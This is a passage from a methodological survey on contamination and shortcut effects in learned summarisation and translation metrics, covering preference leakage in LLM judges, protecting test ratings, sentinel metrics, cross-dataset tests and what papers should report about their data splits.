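Replacing the human ratings in the test is riskier. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) have a language model damage reference texts to six degrees, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. A metric does well if its scores fall as the damage increases. They compare the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking based on human ratings. For question answering, the two rankings often correlated above 0.9. For the summaries in RoSE, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model did the damage and how they prompted it. A developer cannot know which case applies without some human ratings, and Eigler and colleagues accept that new tasks may still need a small human-rated sample.

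### Preference leakage

Contamination can also occur without shared articles or ratings. If one language model writes a system's training data and a related model judges the system, the judge may score the system too high because it has picked up a familiar style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, or "student", on each set of answers. They did this with two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two collections of chatbot questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for two models is

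$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right),\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

If two students are equally good, but each judge picks its own student 62% of the time, the score is (0.62 − 0.50)/0.50 = 24%.

| Pair of models | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

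The score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own student models, without using human ratings. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean either that neither is biased or that both favour the same style. Both high scores involve Gemini, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how much the judges' preferences differ.

Li and colleagues then varied the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

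| Link to the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student learned. Training the student only on the large model's choices between pairs of answers reduced the score from 23.6% to 5.2%. When the student was not trained but was shown a few of the large model's answers in the prompt, the score was −2.7%.

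The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers had recognisable features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled comparisons, asking a judge to be fair did not help, but correcting its scores with a held-out set reduced the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

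A metric trained on machine-made labels may inherit the same problem. If GPT-4o labels the training data, the metric could favour systems trained on GPT-4o's answers, and splitting the data by article would not reveal this. Developers should therefore name the labelling model and test the metric against human ratings, both on systems that learned from that model and on systems that did not. Using a judge from an unrelated model family is a sensible precaution, but the low scores for GPT-4o and Llama show that models from different companies can have similar preferences.

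### Protecting new ratings

The designer of a new rating dataset can make it less likely that future models will read the test ratings. Four defences are available:

| Defence | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Articles newer than the model | Exposure of the texts and ratings in pretraining | Developers train newer models, or the articles repeat older text |
| Ratings kept unreleased | Training on the ratings | Participants tune their metrics on repeated test results |
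| A marker string in every file | Accidental use by developers who filter for the string | Someone publishes a copy without it |
| Encrypted downloads | Automatic collection from the web | Someone publishes a decrypted copy |

Dated articles give the strongest protection at first, but the designer has to pay for new ratings repeatedly. Unreleased ratings give protection for longer if someone keeps scoring the submissions and the number of submissions stays small. In the Eval4NLP test phase, 11 participants made 248 submissions, and two of them made about 50 each. WMT avoids this problem by giving immediate feedback only from automatic metrics.

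A marker string is a long random sequence of characters placed in a dataset's files and found nowhere else. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it was probably trained on one of those files. A model that fails this test may still have been trained on a copy without the string, or may not have memorised it. SummEval circulates in repackaged copies, including the one that Deußer and colleagues used, so a marker in the original files might not have survived in those copies.

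Encrypting test data takes little effort. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends putting the data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it, so that people can open the file but programs that collect plain text from the web get nothing useful. The paper also recommends a licence that forbids modified versions, and asks dataset websites not to display test items in their online viewers. Prompts that contain test items, including those printed in papers, need the same protection.

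None of these measures protects the data while someone is using it. A researcher who tests a judge model hosted on a company's servers has to send it the articles and summaries, which the company may be able to store. The human ratings can stay on the researcher's computer unless the prompt includes some as worked examples.

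## Testing whether a metric's agreement with humans is real

Someone choosing a metric often sees only its reported correlation with human ratings, not how its developers split the data or chose a prompt. Several tests can show whether the correlation is likely to hold on new text. The least demanding tests need only computing time, and the most demanding needs new human ratings.

| Test | What it can detect | What else could produce the same result |
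|---|---|---|
| Compare the metric with models that see only part of the input | Credit for guessing how hard a text is, or for recognising a style | Hard texts really do get worse summaries |
| Give the metric the wrong article | A metric that ignores the article | The summary is bad whatever the article |
| Use another rating dataset | Dependence on one dataset's items or style | Different questions, or systems of similar quality |
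| Compare seen and unseen articles | Memory of the training articles | The unseen articles are harder to judge |
| Collect fresh ratings | Any of these problems, including tuning on the old test | Different raters, or fewer ratings per summary |

### Scores without the necessary information

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained three "sentinel metrics" that lack information needed to evaluate a translation properly. One uses only the source text, another only the candidate translation, and the third only the reference. The source-only and reference-only metrics don't have access to the translation they are scoring, so they can only predict how good translations of that text tend to be.

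Perrella and colleagues trained all three sentinels on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022 and tested them on the 2023 data alongside the metrics entered in that year's contest. The table gives Pearson correlations for Chinese-to-English translation. The last column compares only translations of the same source text, as the within-article correlation does for summaries.

| Metric | Pooled | Within source text |
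|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Sentinel, candidate only | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Sentinel, source only | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.506 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

In the pooled column, the source-only sentinel, which is not given the translations, beat both COMET and GEMBA-MQM. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to mark errors and was not trained on human ratings. When translations are compared only with others of the same source text, the sentinel drops to zero because it gives them all the same score, and GEMBA-MQM moves from seventh place to a shared first.

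Leaked ratings can't explain the sentinels' scores, because the test data came from a later year. The sentinels had learned general patterns, probably including that long sentences are harder to translate well. Splitting the data by article or year doesn't remove such patterns, so Perrella and colleagues recommend comparing only translations of the same source text. Gao and colleagues instead favoured the pooled correlation, which is still needed when scores must be comparable across texts. Anyone who reports it should include a source-only sentinel's score, so that readers can see how much of the correlation can be achieved without reading the translation.

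A developer can also use an article-only predictor to measure memorization. The developer trains it twice, once on a random split of the summaries and once on a split by article, and compares its pooled correlation on the two test sets. The correlation under the split by article, where the test articles are new, shows how well the article's text predicts the ratings. Any further gain under the random split probably comes from remembering individual articles.

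When comparing translations of the same source text, the candidate-only sentinel did about as well as BLEU for Chinese to English. For English to German it reached 0.396, ahead of BERTScore's 0.355. Part of this performance is legitimate, since a reader can judge a translation's fluency without the source. But the sentinel has no source or reference to check meaning against, so a metric that barely beats it has shown little ability to check meaning.

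DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose a statistic that gives this sentinel less credit. For every pair of translations of the same text, they take the difference between the metric's two scores and the difference between the two human scores. They then calculate one Pearson correlation over all these pairs of differences. With $x_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ again standing for the metric's score and the human score of system i on text j, it is

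$$r_{\text{diff}}=c\big(\{(x_{ij}-x_{kj},\;z_{ij}-z_{kj})\}_{i\neq k,\;j=1..M}\big)$$

The subtraction cancels out the part of a metric's score that reflects the text in general, but large differences in quality still count for more than small ones. On the 2024 English–German data, the candidate-only sentinel ranked 16th of 26 metrics under this statistic and sixth under the contest's own pairwise accuracy, which counts only whether each pair is in the right order or correctly tied. However, one extreme score can distort the new statistic.

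Pairwise accuracy can also be fitted to the test ratings. Human raters often give two translations the same score, while most learned metrics almost never do. The organisers therefore treated two metric scores as tied when they were closer than a cut-off, and chose the cut-off that gave each metric its best accuracy on the test ratings. Perrella and colleagues added a little random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which made them no more informative. When few of the human scores were tied, the noisy copy did significantly better than the original, because a cut-off could fit its scores more closely. Choosing the cut-off on held-out data is better, but still not entirely fair, because the share of ties varies between datasets.

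### Does the metric use the shortcut?

The sentinels show that a test rewards a shortcut, but they don't show whether a particular metric uses it. Perrella and colleagues suspect that the best metrics do. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated at 0.750 with those of the source-only sentinel but at only 0.650 with the human ratings. The researchers note that the two metrics have similar designs and largely the same training data, which would make their scores more alike. Noise in the human ratings may also contribute to the gap between the two correlations. The sentinel correlated at 0.540 with those ratings, and if their reliability were 0.52, even a perfect metric would correlate with the sentinel at 0.540/√0.52 ≈ 0.75.

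Translation length gives more direct evidence. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although human raters judged many of them perfect or nearly perfect.

An earlier paper, *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020), reached a similar conclusion about models that estimate translation quality without a reference. These models could do well when given only the source or only the translation. They might capture the translation's fluency and the source's complexity, but they could not model well whether the translation's meaning was right.

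For summaries, a simple feature can serve as the sentinel. Durmus and colleagues used the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. In SummEval, this feature alone ordered 81.0% of system pairs correctly for faithfulness, slightly more than either DAE or FactCC. They also trained a metric whose internal representation was made useless for predicting copying. It correctly ordered 85.3% of all pairs and 59.2% of the pairs of faithful systems that rephrase, compared with 38% of the latter for DAE and FactCC. When a simple feature agrees with human ratings as well as a metric does, there is therefore good reason to look for a subset of the data on which the feature no longer works.

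Changing the input tests the metric itself. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) does this for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, replacing one of the sentences and checking whether the model's answer changes. The models did not always rely on the shortcuts in their training data, so a high sentinel score alone is not enough to reject a metric.

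The same test takes a few minutes to run on a summarisation metric. If an attribution metric gives a summary of the palace guard's fall nearly the same score when the article is replaced with one about a football match, it is not checking the summary against the article. A fluency metric's score should stay the same. For translation, *ACES* (2023) includes cases in which the reference is ambiguous and only the source shows which translation is correct. Metrics that receive a reference tended not to use the source in these cases.

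A metric can pass all these checks and still depend on a shortcut. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, warns that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when a model given partial input scores near chance. Some shortcuts require both parts of the input. For example, a metric that relies on the amount of copying needs both the article and the summary to measure it.

### Results on other datasets

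Testing a metric on a second rating dataset shows whether it works beyond the articles, raters and instructions it learned from. One such test compares the *SEAHORSE* metrics with a metric trained on mFACE. The table extends this comparison from the five shared languages to all of mFACE's languages and gives Pearson correlations.

| Quality rated in mFACE | *SEAHORSE* metric | Metric trained on mFACE |
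|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Informativeness | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The tie on attribution is strong evidence for the *SEAHORSE* metric, because the competing metric was trained on data with the same raters, languages and systems as the test set, and perhaps on other summaries of the same articles. Any of these advantages could explain the competing metric's lead of 0.07 on informativeness. The wording of the questions also matters, since the mFACE question was whether a summary was good, and the closest *SEAHORSE* question is about conciseness.

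On comprehensibility, the *SEAHORSE* metric's agreement with human ratings fell from 0.52 on its own test set to 0.15 on mFACE. Contamination is an unlikely cause, because the *SEAHORSE* test set uses articles kept out of training. A better explanation is that mFACE's six systems are almost equally comprehensible, which leaves little variation to predict. The result also depends on the measure. By ROC-AUC, the *SEAHORSE* metric did better than its rival on comprehensibility, at 0.70 against 0.61.

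*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) shows how much a metric's correlation with human ratings can fall when the translations span a narrow range of quality. On English–German data from 2023, XCOMET-XL's Spearman correlation was 0.713 over all translations and 0.454 over the high-quality ones. BLEU's correlation also fell, from 0.193 to 0.094, even though BLEU is not trained and so cannot have memorised anything.

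The mix of systems in a dataset can also change which metric agrees best with human ratings. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* finds that for 26% to 33% of system pairs in five sets of translation ratings, one system conveyed the meaning better and the other was more fluent. If the systems in a dataset differ mainly in how well they convey meaning, metrics that focus on meaning will do better on that dataset. A metric can therefore rank first on one dataset and lower on another even if it memorised nothing from the first.

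### Leaked items and familiar styles

A metric may do well on another dataset because it was trained on data from that dataset. *SEAHORSE* also tests its attribution metric on TRUE, a collection of English datasets labelled for whether one text supports another. It compares the metric with a model trained on six datasets of sentence pairs, including the training sets of three datasets in TRUE. The figures are ROC-AUC.

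| Dataset in TRUE | *SEAHORSE* metric | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (rival used its training set) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| VitaminC (rival used its training set) | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| PAWS (rival used its training set) | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| FRANK | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SummEval | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| XSum-Faith | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail part | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| QAGS, XSum part | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Three dialogue datasets, average | 0.84 | 0.87 |

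The rival metric has the higher average over all 11 datasets, 0.87 against 0.86 for the *SEAHORSE* metric. But the rival had used the training sets of three of those datasets, and without those three the *SEAHORSE* metric leads by 0.87 to 0.83. *SEAHORSE* marks the three with asterisks, so readers can check this calculation.

Nothing suggests that the rival had seen the test items. It had learned how the makers of those datasets built their examples and where they drew the line between supported and unsupported. This familiarity is harmless if people will use the metric on similar material. Leaked test items are a more serious problem, because a metric's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy even on new items of the same kind.

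Leaked test items and familiarity with a kind of text call for different checks. To check for leaked items, a developer can remove every test item that has a match in the training data and recalculate the result. Familiarity remains after this removal and shows up only when the metric is tested on another kind of text. The *SEAHORSE* metric had some familiarity because XSum is one of its sources, but its largest lead was on the part of QAGS that uses CNN/DailyMail, which is not one of its sources. To rule out leaked items as well, a developer would have to compare the BBC stories in the metric's XL-Sum training data with the XSum articles in TRUE.

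*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* gives the clearest measurement of how much metrics lose on unfamiliar data. Its biomedical ratings cover 21 systems and 11 language directions. Because some texts are harder to judge than others, the study measures each metric's lead over the average of three metrics that compare words or characters (BLEU, chrF and TER), rather than just comparing correlations between domains. The average Kendall's tau for those three metrics was 0.142 on WMT data and 0.168 on biomedical texts.

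| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, trained partly on marked errors | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET, trained on 0–100 scores | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| BERTScore (no training on ratings) | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| GEMBA (prompted language model) | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

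The metrics trained on WMT ratings lost much of their lead, while BERTScore kept most of its own. Further experiments suggest that training on ratings caused the loss. Adapting the underlying language model to biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training data raised the metric's correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

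There are two reasons for caution. GEMBA also lost its lead, although its developers had not fine-tuned it on ratings, and nobody outside the company behind its language model knows what that model was trained on. The baseline was also not very stable, since BLEU rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER fell from 0.140 to 0.100. Even so, the version of COMET trained on 0–100 scores was the best metric on biomedical texts, so a metric that loses part of its advantage in a new domain may remain the best one available.

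### Seen and unseen articles

To detect leaked articles specifically, a tester can compare a metric's agreement with humans on articles from its training data with its agreement on other articles. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2025) gives a similar example for a language model, in which GPT-4 solved all ten Codeforces programming problems tested from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. A gap that large is hard to explain without contamination, but a smaller one might only mean that the newer problems were harder.

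A developer who can retrain the metric can remove differences in difficulty:

1. Divide the rated articles at random into halves A and B, and set aside a fifth of the summaries in each half for testing.
2. Train one copy of the metric on the remaining summaries in A, and another on those in B.
3. Score all the summaries set aside with both copies.
4. For each copy, subtract its correlation on unseen articles from its correlation on seen ones. Average the two differences.

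If the summaries in half A are easier to judge, the difference rises for the first copy and falls by about the same amount for the second, so the average mostly reflects the benefit of having seen the articles. Developers should use the pooled correlation because memorized article averages do not affect the within-article correlation. They can also report the within-article correlation to check whether the metric has memorized particular details or wordings.

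Someone who cannot retrain the metric needs fresh ratings. The new articles should come from the same source as the old ones, with summaries by the same systems and the same instructions for raters. If the metric agrees less well with the new ratings, two checks can help explain why. The new raters can rate a sample of the old summaries, and if the metric agrees less well with them there too, the raters are part of the reason. The tester can also score both sets with a metric that was not trained on ratings, such as ROUGE. If that metric's agreement with the ratings drops just as much, the new summaries are probably harder to judge.

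The number of ratings per summary has to match as well. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.59 with the average of three ratings, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.5. The metric's expected correlation with single ratings is 0.59 × 0.71/0.87 ≈ 0.48. A tester who collected only one rating per summary would therefore see a drop of 0.11 even without contamination.

### How many articles a fresh test needs

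The *SEAHORSE* attribution metric has a correlation of 0.59 on its own test set. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.49, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Fisher's method, introduced earlier for confidence intervals, turns the two correlations into 0.678 and 0.536, a difference of 0.142. If the old correlation is known almost exactly, the number of independent summaries needed is

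$$n=3+\left(\frac{2.80}{0.142}\right)^2\approx 394$$

If the tester has to measure the old correlation on a sample of the same size, the uncertainty doubles and each sample needs about 785 items. If there are several summaries per article, the tester has to multiply both numbers by the design effect. The table again assumes ρ is 0.2.

| Summaries per article | Articles, old correlation known | Rated summaries | Articles in each of two equal samples |
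|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 | 394 | 785 |
| 3 | 184 | 552 | 367 |
| 8 | 119 | 952 | 236 |

Three summaries per article is a reasonable compromise. At RoSE's pay rates for crowd workers, 552 single ratings would cost about $80 to $300, though trained raters would cost more.

Smaller tests can miss serious problems. Splitting SummEval by article might leave 20 articles for testing, with 16 summaries each. If ρ were 0.2, those 320 summaries would give only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the correlation would have to fall from 0.59 to about 0.34 for the tester to have an 80% chance of noticing. If ρ were zero, a fall to 0.48 would give the same chance.

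A test can miss a real drop in correlation. With the sample sizes in the table's second column, a fresh correlation of 0.57 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.63, so the real drop could be as large as 0.09. The tester should report this interval along with the test result.

### What a paper should state

Many of these tests would be unnecessary if developers described their data fully. Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes a language model's results on public benchmarks should also release the training data or report how much of each benchmark occurs in it, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. They examined the main models of 30 developers and found that only nine met this standard. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published a figure for each benchmark and explained how they calculated it. Zhang and colleagues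 did not assess the quality of these methods.

Checking for overlap is easier for a learned metric, because the human ratings used in training are usually a small dataset and the developer can compare every item with the test set. Only the underlying language model's training data may remain unknown, and the developer can report that in the paper.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Source split | The benchmark, version and split of every rated article, with identifiers, separately for training and test ratings |
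| Grouping unit | What stayed whole on one side of the split, and which systems and raters occur on both sides |
| Overlap counts | How many test articles, summaries and references have a match in the training data, how the developers searched, and the result without the matching items |
| Tuning data | Which ratings helped to choose settings, prompts, cut-offs and the released version, and how many variants the developers tried |
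| Agreement | The formula for the correlation, the number of ratings per summary, and the score of a model with partial input |
| Permitted uses | Whether others may train on each part, and on which articles they should not use the resulting metric to develop systems |

Much of this fits into a few lines, as in the description of the yearly split in *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*. A statement for an invented dataset of German summaries could read:

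The training ratings cover 750 articles from MLSum's validation split, and the test ratings cover 250 others from the same split. All summaries of an article are in the same set, and the same eight systems produced the summaries in both sets. No test article shares an identifier or any 13-word sequence with a training article. Settings were chosen from 12 variants using 75 of the training articles. The test ratings are for testing only. Developers who use a metric trained on this dataset should choose between systems on other validation articles.

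This shows that the test covers new articles but not new systems, and that MLSum's own test split is untouched. Later developers can use the last two sentences and the identifiers to see exactly which articles to leave out, though this cannot stop anyone from misusing the ratings.
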